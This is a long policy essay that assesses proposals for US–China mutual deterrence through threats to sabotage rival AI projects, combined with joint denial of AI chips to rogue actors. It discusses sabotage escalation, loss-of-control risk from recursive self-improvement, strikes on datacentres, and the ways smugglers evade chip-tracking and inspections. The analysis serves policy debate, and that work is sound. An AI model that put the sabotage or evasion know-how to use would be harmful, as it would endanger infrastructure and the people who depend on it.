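# Mutual AI deterrence between the United States and China combined with joint denial of computing power to rogue actors

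## What do the 2025 proposals ask Washington and Beijing to do?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) asks great powers, chiefly the United States and China, to stand ready to sabotage any project through which a rival tries to use artificial intelligence to dominate the world. It calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It also asks these powers to keep the hardware behind advanced AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. The plan is modelled on the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow threatened each other with nuclear weapons but still worked together to keep other countries from getting them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers.

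### Chips, threats and the bomb

AI chips are specialised processors that developers run in large numbers, first to train a model on data and then to operate it for users. Compute is the computing power that these chips supply from datacentres. People who want to control AI often focus on chips because inspectors can count them, whereas anyone who gets hold of a trained model can copy the file. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that frontier development takes thousands of AI chips, that the chips are expensive (sixteen of Nvidia's H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and that they come from a concentrated supply chain.

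*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines deterrence as "shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behavior". The other side can still act but decides not to because it expects to regret it. Deterrence therefore works only on people who hear the threat, believe it and have something they would hate to lose.

The famous case of mutual deterrence is mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after being struck first. This ability, which strategists call a secure second strike, came from keeping enough weapons where a surprise attack couldn't reach them all, such as in submarines, and it made a first strike suicidal. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* credits this guaranteed retaliation with keeping the nuclear peace, though each side explored weapons and doctrines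 that might have let it escape this mutual vulnerability.

Nonproliferation is the effort to stop a weapon from spreading to those who lack it by denying them the means to make it. Governments guard fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in nuclear bombs, and restrict trade in the chemicals used to make nerve gas. The method suits people who aren't deterred by threats, because they can't make the weapon without the ingredients.

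### Three parts, one of them a forecast

In this debate, superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* bases the case for MAIM on what could happen if a state builds superintelligence. If the state keeps control of it, it could undermine its rivals' security, perhaps by inventing weapons that make their nuclear arsenals useless. If the state loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases so, according to this argument, they will sabotage it or threaten to. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference in a training run to missile strikes on a datacentre.

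Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors with hardly any human involvement. AI that merely assists human researchers doesn't count, and they don't want rivals to attack every large AI project. They worry that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody else could close, and that the people running it might not be able to control the AI it produced.

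Despite its name, MAIM resembles MAD only in part. Under MAD a state strikes back after an attack, whereas under MAIM it strikes earlier, while the dangerous system is still being built. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference and compare MAIM to the American effort to head off Iran's nuclear programme. They call the comparison with MAD a teaching aid and base their case on features specific to AI, above all the size and fragility of the datacentres. Mazarr draws a harsher conclusion from the same difference, arguing that MAIM makes a policy of striking first, when MAD depended on first strikes being futile.

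Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims that several critics had treated as one. The first is a prediction that threats of sabotage will stop any country from building superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that people try to bring about a slow joint advance under continued threat, because it is the safest path available. Hendrycks and his co-authors hold both. They think great powers are already drifting towards sabotage and would do so without anyone's advice, so they ask Washington and Beijing to make the drift less dangerous. Some of the measures they propose go against a security planner's instincts. They ask each government to build datacentres far from cities, so that an attack on one kills few people and is less likely to start a war, and not to fortify them so heavily that the rival sees a bid for dominance. They also ask each side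 to tell the other in advance which acts would bring which response, and to let it see some of what happens inside its datacentres. The most minimal version needs no treaty, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, while the more stable versions include verification, meaning ways for each side to check what the other is doing.

The second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, is more conventional. The Center for AI Safety divides it into three tasks. Compute security means tracking high-end AI chips and preventing smuggling. Information security means protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces and that are in effect the model. AI security means that developers build in safeguards to detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for known pathogens. Chips matter most for joint denial, in which rivals cooperate to keep a dangerous technology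 from third parties, because chips are what two governments could most easily track.

The third part is competitiveness. States would keep building AI, put it into their armed forces and make their own AI chips, so that an invasion of Taiwan, where most of the advanced ones are made, wouldn't cut off the supply. None of the proposals calls for disarmament. They mainly address American readers. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls for MAIM "supplemented by robust nonproliferation" and by new investment in American industry, partly because Chinese competition could erode the West's advantage in chips. Beijing would therefore be helping to police a technology in which Washington intends to stay ahead of China.

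### Intent for superpowers, capability for everyone else

The plan uses deterrence for superpowers and limits on capability for rogue actors. Superpowers can hurt one another and have cities, economies and governments to lose, so deterrence can influence their intent. Rogue actors, by which Hendrycks and colleagues mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, may not respond to threats in the same way. The only dependable way to stop them is to keep AI chips, model weights and dangerous AI services out of their reach.

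Hendrycks applies the same division to guarding model weights. When he announced the paper, he urged AI companies to aim for security that can keep out terrorists and disloyal insiders, and to worry less about keeping out a superpower, which is extremely hard and, in his view, much less important. Leaving a gap that Chinese intelligence might exploit makes sense within the plan, though most security officials would find it odd. A rival that can look inside a project is less likely to panic about it, whereas a terrorist group with a stolen model is accountable to nobody.

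Rogue actors include both terrorist groups and pariah states, and threats may not work equally well on both. The case for denying chips is strongest for terrorists, who have no capital city to threaten. The rulers of a small pariah state usually want very much to survive, so threats might deter them. For these states, the case for denial is closer to prudence, since keeping chips from them is safer than relying on a threat. Denial may also be harder politically, because a pariah state may have a great power as its patron, while no great power is likely to defend a terrorist group's right to buy processors.

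Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that deterrence depends on keeping AI chips from rogue actors. Clear warnings about sabotage do little good, they say, if an extremist faction or a reckless regime has a large stock of chips, because the warnings only affect those who weigh consequences. Like MAD, MAIM therefore requires that the most dangerous capabilities stay with rational actors, so a customs officer who stops a shipment of smuggled chips is helping to preserve deterrence between the superpowers.

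Deterrence is also supposed to help keep computing power from rogue actors. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that governments won't rush to let foreigners inspect their datacentres, but they think the threat of sabotage could change that. A government that fears an attack has a reason to show that its project is harmless, and a rival able to attack can demand that it do so. The tools that result from this bargaining, such as technical means of checking which country a chip is in, could then serve both deterrence and denial.

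"Keeping chips from others" can mean denying compute to terrorists and rogue states, or stopping powerful states from acquiring or using it. Hendrycks distinguished the two when he released the paper. He called the second worth considering and said that the paper concentrates on the first, which he described as "incentive-compatible", meaning that each party would want to do what the arrangement requires out of self-interest. He compared chips to nuclear material. The United States wants Russia to know where its own fissile material is, because stolen plutonium could end up anywhere. He argued that powerful nations will likewise want other states to know where their own high-end chips are.

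This is a good argument, but it may not fully support joint denial. It gives Washington and Beijing each a reason to want the other to keep careful records of its own chips, but no reason to share their own records. The two governments could achieve a good deal without sharing records if each tracked its own chips and perhaps pressed its allies and customers to do the same. Closer cooperation, such as a common register of chips or joint inspections, would need a separate justification.

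### The strategies they turned down

Hendrycks and colleagues call their approach a multipolar strategy and contrast it with three others. One leaves AI developers, chips and models unrestricted, which does nothing to keep the technology from terrorists. Another is a voluntary moratorium, in which companies or countries agree to stop developing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that either side could break the promise at any time, and that wary rivals won't make it without some way to catch and block violations.

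Their fullest argument is against a national project, often called an "AI Manhattan Project", to build superintelligence first and use it to gain a monopoly on power. Hendrycks argues that rivals would see such a project coming and that its datacentres would be easy to find and hit. If he is right, the project would provoke an attack that defeats it. Many researchers at American laboratories have family or backgrounds in rival nations, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Securing the project against a determined superpower would also take so much time and money that the United States might lose its lead.

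### Other ways to combine restraint and denial

Later proposals have kept some of these parts and replaced others. The most ambitious is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit is severe, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100 chips outside a monitored facility.

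The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would limit computing power worldwide, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors would deny it only to a short list of rogue actors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing limits elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in probably a couple of years. The two powers would therefore have to control everyone's chips, including those of friendly democracies, through export controls, sanctions and, if those failed, disruption of forbidden projects. The treaty's drafters accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. *The Closing Window* (2026) asks for less, at least at first. Governments would track AI hardware, keep the chip supply chain concentrated, and exchange information about large datacentres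 and AI capabilities, so that they could restrain AI together if they ever judged it necessary.

Mazarr, of the American policy research institute RAND, proposes dropping the threats instead. Under his plan, Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would disperse and harden its own so that an attack would achieve little. He still wants the two to coordinate on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) keeps a threat, but of throttling rather than sabotage. He argues that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use this threat to bring about mutual throttling.

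Brookings, a Washington think tank, published essays in which American and Chinese members of a joint dialogue discuss whether their countries could coordinate against the misuse of AI by non-state actors, and whether action by the two alone would be enough. One contributor, Kyle Chan, points out that frontier models are already widely available to the public at very low cost. That complicates any plan to keep chips from rogue actors, since a terrorist who can rent a capable model has little need for a datacentre.

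People can evidently want joint denial without MAIM, but *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the bolder claim that the two belong together and strengthen each other. This would require each government to keep the ability to wreck the other's datacentres, and to say openly that it might, while relying on the same adversary to keep dangerous chips from rogue actors. It is unclear whether two hostile powers can do both at once.

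## Would the threat of sabotage restrain a rival's AI project?

There is little point in working out how to combine sabotage threats with cooperation over AI chips unless those threats would change a rival's behavior. For that, the threatening government must be able to do enough damage to make racing not worth the risk, recognize when the rival's project becomes dangerous, and dare to act.

### From spying to war

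Under MAIM, a government that fears a rival's AI project can respond in steps, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an escalation ladder. Espionage is the mildest step and mostly serves to find out whether the project is a threat. Covert sabotage comes next, such as spoiling a training run, followed by overt cyberattacks. Physical attacks on datacentres or their power supply are more drastic, and wider hostilities, which threaten targets unrelated to AI, are more drastic still.

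In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sees some sense in escalating gradually, because each step gives the other government a chance to back down and lets an attacker who doubts the milder methods find out whether it needs harsher ones. Delaney thinks the early steps could also show Washington where Beijing's limits lie. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

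The 2025 strategy relies on talks and inspections, as well as remote datacentres, to limit escalation between the two sides. The two governments would discuss red lines, beyond which sabotage would follow, and revise them as the technology changed. Inspectors, with help from AI, would check what a datacentre was doing, so that nobody attacked one that was only running a public chatbot.

Another reason not to harden the datacentres is that, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the standoff would become dangerously unstable if frontier projects were so resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage that missiles were the only threat left. A government that leaves a way in for its rival's hackers makes a missile strike less likely, but it has to trust the rival to stop at hacking and to use the opening for sabotage rather than to steal the model.

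### A blow before the finish line

MAD relies on deterrence by punishment, in which a state holds back because it would end up worse off even if its act succeeded. MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial, in which the state expects the act itself to fail. Abecassis notes that denial is often steadier and less likely to escalate, but that it may not deter anyone unless it makes failure almost certain. Denial gives way to punishment only at the top of the MAIM ladder, where the attacker strikes targets other than the AI project.

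*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why nuclear punishment works so well. Let V be what a state would gain from a successful first strike, π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, D the damage the state suffers if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attempt. The strike breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which means that V must reach

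V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

before attacking makes sense. Suppose that I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, a prize of about 122 is enough to justify it. At 10%, the prize would have to be 9,100. A secure second strike pushes π towards zero and the necessary prize towards infinity, and a state that simply waits survives.

Waiting is much less safe in the same paper's model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human abilities. The winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser cannot threaten a second strike. If the winner fails to control its AI, both are ruined. MAIM is meant to make up for the missing second strike by having the laggard act earlier, while it can still hurt the leader.

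Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that early sabotage compares badly with nuclear retaliation. They list seven conditions that made retaliation dependable: the trigger was unmistakable, the warning was clear, the attacker was known, the counterstrike would survive the first blow, it would get through, nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understood the arrangement. They think MAIM either lacks these conditions or can't count on them.

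Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Wildeford and Delaney are judging a preventive strategy by the standards of a retaliatory one. They are right that a preventive strategy doesn't depend on surviving a first strike, since a state that sabotages a project early still has its own forces intact. Their aim is also more modest than that of MAD, because they want to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years until states can agree on something more stable. But any kind of deterrence needs a clear trigger, an effective blow and a shared understanding, so their reply answers only part of Wildeford and Delaney's list.

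Hendrycks and Khoja are also half right about attribution. They say the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can tell who did it, which is true if the saboteur only wants the project to fail. But they also want early sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line, and an unexplained breakdown conveys that poorly. The engineers may blame a bug, or the government may blame one country for sabotage by another. A government that wants to use sabotage to bargain has to admit what it did and risk retaliation.

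### What a race is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a government values abandoning its bid for superintelligence at 0 and succeeding at 100, and that it would lose an investment of 10 if saboteurs ended the project. If p is the chance of sabotage, and the project otherwise succeeds, racing is worth 100(1 − p) − 10p on average. This is positive until p reaches 100/110, so the threat of losing only the investment deters the government only if the chance of sabotage is above about 91%. A further penalty of 90, perhaps from sanctions or attacks on other assets, would raise the total loss to 100 and lower the break-even chance to 50%.

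The result depends heavily on what the government gets if it stops. The table keeps success at 100 and varies the rest. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Value of stopping | Value if sabotage succeeds | Racing pays until the chance of sabotage passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs only the investment | 0 | −10 | 91% |
| Sabotage brings a further penalty of 90 | 0 | −100 | 50% |
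| The investment is lost even if the government stops | −10 | −10 | 100% |
| A government that stops keeps other AI work worth 40, which sabotage would destroy | 40 | −10 | 55% |
| The rival wins if the government stops | −100 | −10 | No chance of sabotage is high enough |

In a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a state that halts its AI development loses its programme, which is about what it would lose to a successful attack. It may as well carry on and hope that the attack never comes or fails.

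Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that won't stop. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. They also suggest tying the threat to the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion, so that the rival turns to safer ones.

The points about money and intentions support MAIM only as a way to slow a determined rival, not stop it, so the objection largely stands. The point about methods is stronger, because a government that forgoes a recursion keeps its companies, datacentres and ordinary research, all of which it might lose in an attack. In the example, if this other work is worth 40, the break-even falls from 91% to 55% without any extra punishment. The RAND objection is therefore strongest if the rival demands an end to the whole programme, and much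 weaker if it demands an end to one way of running it.

Deterrence fails completely in the example if the rival would win as soon as the government stopped. Each side must believe that the other is holding back too, which is why MAIM's defenders care so much about inspection. Delaney argues that Washington would probably escalate if Beijing sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. In Delaney's view, however, if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself in exchange for an American slowdown.

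Fear of losing control of its AI would make a government easier to deter. If success is worth 100 when the AI stays under control and −100 when it doesn't, a government that thought both outcomes equally likely would expect to gain nothing on average, so it would need little deterring. But a leader who dismisses this danger, or who thinks the rival will run the risk anyway, is much harder to deter.

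The RAND critics also object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state seeking total dominance is the one doing the coercing, and that its rivals are defending themselves. This is a fair answer if the state really is doing so. It does not help a country whose rival has mistaken an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance, and each government will tend to see its own projects as defensive.

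### How much damage sabotage would do

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that frontier AI was vulnerable to any capable state. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in datacentres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories was remarkably lax, and the supply chains for the best chips were so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but only by spending time and money that it needed for the race.

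Abecassis accepts that sabotage would do damage but doubts it would stop a rival's project. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware also varies in type and is spread across different sites and operators, so a defender would have a good chance of stopping an attack before it reached everything. Wildeford and Delaney add that owners can rebuild a ruined datacentre or move the work elsewhere, and that developers may learn to train models across many scattered sites.

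The 2026 war between the United States and Iran provided the first real evidence of what happens when a state attacks datacentres from the air. In early March, days after American air strikes began, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), AWS said that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged equipment there.

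*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the strikes as probably the first deliberate air strikes on datacentres in any conflict. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran chose the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces run some of their computing on Amazon Web Services (AWS), including Anthropic's AI model Claude for certain intelligence tasks. It is unclear whether the strikes interrupted any of this work.

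The attacks took the sites offline and disrupted banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region. Datacentres depend on cooling units and generators that stand in the open, and their fences and cameras guard against intruders on the ground. Cloud companies have other sites take over if one goes down, but Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this protection failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

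The damage also lasted. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that AWS announced in September that it couldn't recover data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. But by then most customers had used backups or copies to resume work in other regions. Iran had reportedly hit the Bahrain site again with cruise missiles in July, and Iranian state media claimed the site was destroyed. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* found no apparent effect on Amazon's services, because the company had moved its customers away long before.

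Hendrycks and Khoja were right that a state with modest means can disable an expensive datacentre. A site still out of action after six months has suffered more than a brief setback that a developer can fix by restoring a saved copy. But the datacentres' work mostly carried on elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney expected.

A developer in the middle of a large training run would find it harder to move its work elsewhere than a bank would, because it needs thousands of AI chips at once and few companies have that many sitting idle. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. But the number of possible targets is growing quickly. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, and recently announced its third datacentre campus in Louisiana. Each campus is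 a large fixed target, but a country with many of them can lose one and continue its AI work.

Abecassis underrates delay in concluding that it is too small a setback to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. If the gap is still that small, a six-month delay would erase the American lead. The leader could still build superintelligence eventually, but it could no longer count on being the only one to have it, and sole possession is what the rival fears most.

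The effect disappears if both sides sabotage each other. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the players representing the United States and China often did so in secret, and both projects slowed down but continued. Sabotage therefore looks better suited to keeping one country from pulling far ahead than to preventing superintelligence from being built, which is a problem for anyone whose main worry is losing control of it.

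### Knowing when to act

A saboteur also has to know when to strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose the intelligence recursion as the clearest red line. Abecassis replies that it comes far too late. AI that can develop software on its own is useful to any company, but it could also be used to develop its successors, and a decisive weapon might follow soon after. A foreign intelligence service would have to notice the change and persuade its government to act in the time left.

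Abecassis also doubts that the line would be visible. AI takes over research gradually, so a country could approach a recursion in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, doesn't help much, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often find ways to improve it after training.

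Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Laws work with vague terms such as "reasonable", and governments can clarify what they mean over time.

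The critics are right about precision. A vague red line can deter a country from crossing it in one large step, but it is less useful against a country that advances gradually, because the rival must decide that the latest small step is worth a confrontation when the previous ones weren't. The argument about speed is harder to settle because it depends on forecasts. If recursive AI self-improvement took only days, as some writers think possible, a threat to interrupt it would be almost worthless.

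As a fallback for this case, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that inspection could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, perhaps based on the production of advanced chips or on how many of them a country gathers in one place, so their positions are closer here than their dispute suggests. But a line drawn this early would forbid much ordinary business, and a government that bombed a half-built datacentre could hardly claim to have stopped an imminent bid for world power.

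Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments could misjudge a rival's progress by tracking chips, compute and datacentres, because a new algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data can matter just as much. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials after its release in January 2025. Its developers had used much less infrastructure than their American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts, and it takes place in many laboratories at once. Spying on all of them would add to the tension, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

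A government could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is racing for superintelligence. They might recommend sabotaging a harmless project, and China might retaliate. The analysts could also miss a real breakthrough. Because missing one might be fatal, a frightened government has reason to strike on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, has reason to strike first.

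Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say the danger comes from the race itself, which MAIM only tries to manage. This is convincing for a missed breakthrough, which would be just as dangerous if nobody had proposed MAIM, but less convincing for a false alarm. A government that has prepared an attack and announced that it might use it can turn an analyst's mistake into a crisis much faster than one that has done neither. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that intelligence agencies prepare such attacks anyway, since that is their job. If so, talks about red lines and inspections are an improvement, but the open threats that go with them could still make a false alarm worse.

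Abecassis calls it circular to expect threats of sabotage to win access for inspectors, because a government can't credibly threaten to respond to work it can't see. But ordinary spying can provide some initial information, and lax security at many laboratories makes that easier. Arnold thinks China has the advantage in spying. American laboratories are fairly open, while the leading Chinese companies work closely with a state that watches its own people. But those companies regularly publish their models, which removes some of China's advantage.

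### Daring to act

Even a government that could do the damage, and knew when to do it, might be afraid to. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of sabotage can itself be deterred. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who wanted to cripple an American AI project with a cyberattack would therefore have to consider the possibility of nuclear war, and they might prefer to risk American dominance.

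Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of a successful vague threat strengthens this objection. They observe that no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. If fear of American retaliation explains this, the same fear should protect American datacentres, at least from large, easily traced attacks. Threats of smaller, quieter attacks are more believable, but a well-defended project is also most likely to survive those attacks.

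When Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025, there was also a strong norm against physical attacks. Training AI was a normal business activity, and firing missiles at a datacentre was considered unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expected norms to adapt, as they had with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. The strikes on AWS suggest that the norm was weaker than it looked. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, expects such attacks to become more common as AI becomes more important.

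But Iran was already at war with the United States, and it hit an American company's property in other countries. It was also trying to hurt an enemy, not to stop an AI project from reaching a threshold. China would face a very different decision if it were at peace with the United States and considering a strike on Louisiana. The Iranian attacks make the threat easier to imagine, but they are weak evidence of whether one nuclear power would carry it out on another's soil.

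Russia may be more likely than China to attack. Delaney thinks it could have more reason to resort to sabotage because it can't compete in AI, while China can hope to catch up by copying or stealing what the Americans build. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in Russia's position might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

Much depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to superintelligence as American ones. Delaney is less sure, and reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If these doubts last, Chinese leaders may not threaten a project that they don't expect to succeed. An American government that took superintelligence seriously would then have little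 reason to fear Chinese sabotage until quite late in the race.

Delaney estimates the odds for the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will respond to that expectation with sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they are a useful corrective to the idea that MAIM is simply how great powers will behave. A 25% chance of a serious delay is still large enough for a government to plan for.

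Other researchers would rather prepare for a rival's progress than threaten to stop it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Wildeford and Delaney mention a harsher option, in which Washington hardens its datacentres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They admit this is risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines.

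A country can do any of this without its rival's permission, and the strikes in the Gulf have given it a good reason to start. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, has suggested that datacentres in the Middle East may need missile defences. A government that protects its datacentres from Iran also protects them from China, but under MAIM it would leave them exposed.

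## How would AI chips be kept from rogue actors, and how much would that stop?

Threats may not deter rogue actors, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on denying them compute. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Officials would track each chip's location from the factory until it was destroyed.

### From factory to scrapyard

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders a thousand chips. The seller would first apply for a licence that lists the chips, the buyer and any transfers the buyer plans. In the United States, the application would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls. A company with a clean record might get an exemption, but it would have to report every resale or relocation of the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could start soon, because exporters already know this kind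 of paperwork.

Gaps in the ownership record are most likely to appear at resale. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells partly through server builders and distributors, and the distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that Nvidia isn't liable for what happens after a resale unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. They rate ten checks that governments could introduce in about a year, and following the paperwork is among the weakest because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. They suggest that BIS set up a central register of serial numbers and owners.

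Inspectors would then visit the datacentre, compare serial numbers with the register and check that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits as highly effective but too expensive to use routinely. Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that smugglers set out dummy servers with copied labels after shipping the real ones to China, and that one smuggler posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

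Hendrycks and colleagues propose using tamper-evident cameras to monitor the racks between visits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material. Avellar and Grunewald give video only a middling rating because software can now fake a live feed. They suggest that auditors ask for unscripted actions during the session, such as opening a particular server.

They have more confidence in a method that does not require sending inspectors. An agency would pick chips at random from the register and give the owner a day or two to deliver them to a nearby American embassy. Owners could probably tolerate this, since staff at one American supercomputing centre already replaced about nine in every 2,000 chips each year because of faults.

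Random requests are much better at catching large-scale smuggling than at catching someone who needs only a handful of chips. If 100 of the Malaysian company's 1,000 chips had gone missing, 20 random requests would expose the loss about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). If only 16 had gone missing, the chance would drop to about 28%.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to reveal undeclared datacentres, but small ones could escape notice. A site with thousands of chips is hard to hide because it needs a lot of power and cooling, whereas sixteen chips fit in one cabinet. Inspectors can also miss a lot if they concentrate on declared sites, as the IAEA did in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

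When the company retires a chip, officials would verify its destruction, so that nobody could report it broken and then sell it. If a chip was found with an unauthorized user, the offender would face fines, prosecution or a ban on further purchases. All this takes staff, but BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would be enough. They want private companies to do much of the checking, perhaps including auditors accredited by BIS.

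### Finding a chip by the speed of light

Satellite navigation doesn't work well for tracking chips. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, the signals often can't get through the walls of a datacentre, and smugglers can fake them. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. The main proposal for using this method on AI chips is *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group.

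A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a short challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves which chip it is. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most about 100 km from the server for each millisecond the round trip takes.

Suppose the Malaysian company's chips reply to a server in Singapore in 8 milliseconds. They must be within 800 km of it, which is consistent with Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. They can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The 800 km circle also includes much of Sumatra, so a second server in Kuala Lumpur would help narrow down the location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine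 delays from several servers to estimate the most likely location.

The method gives a maximum distance, so a smuggler who slows a reply down, for instance by sending it on a detour, only makes the chip look farther away. Speeding a reply up is harder than slowing it down. But ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes and runs well below the limit, so an inspector who assumes typical speeds will draw a smaller circle, and a smuggler with a fast private line might make a distant chip appear to be inside it. A smuggler who gains control of a landmark server can also falsify the measurement. Avellar and Grunewald recommend more landmarks near high-risk countries and a register of where each chip should be.

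A poor connection can slow an honest owner's replies and make the chip look smuggled. A small feasibility exercise, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, found frequent false alarms. An agency would therefore need to treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, not as proof of smuggling.

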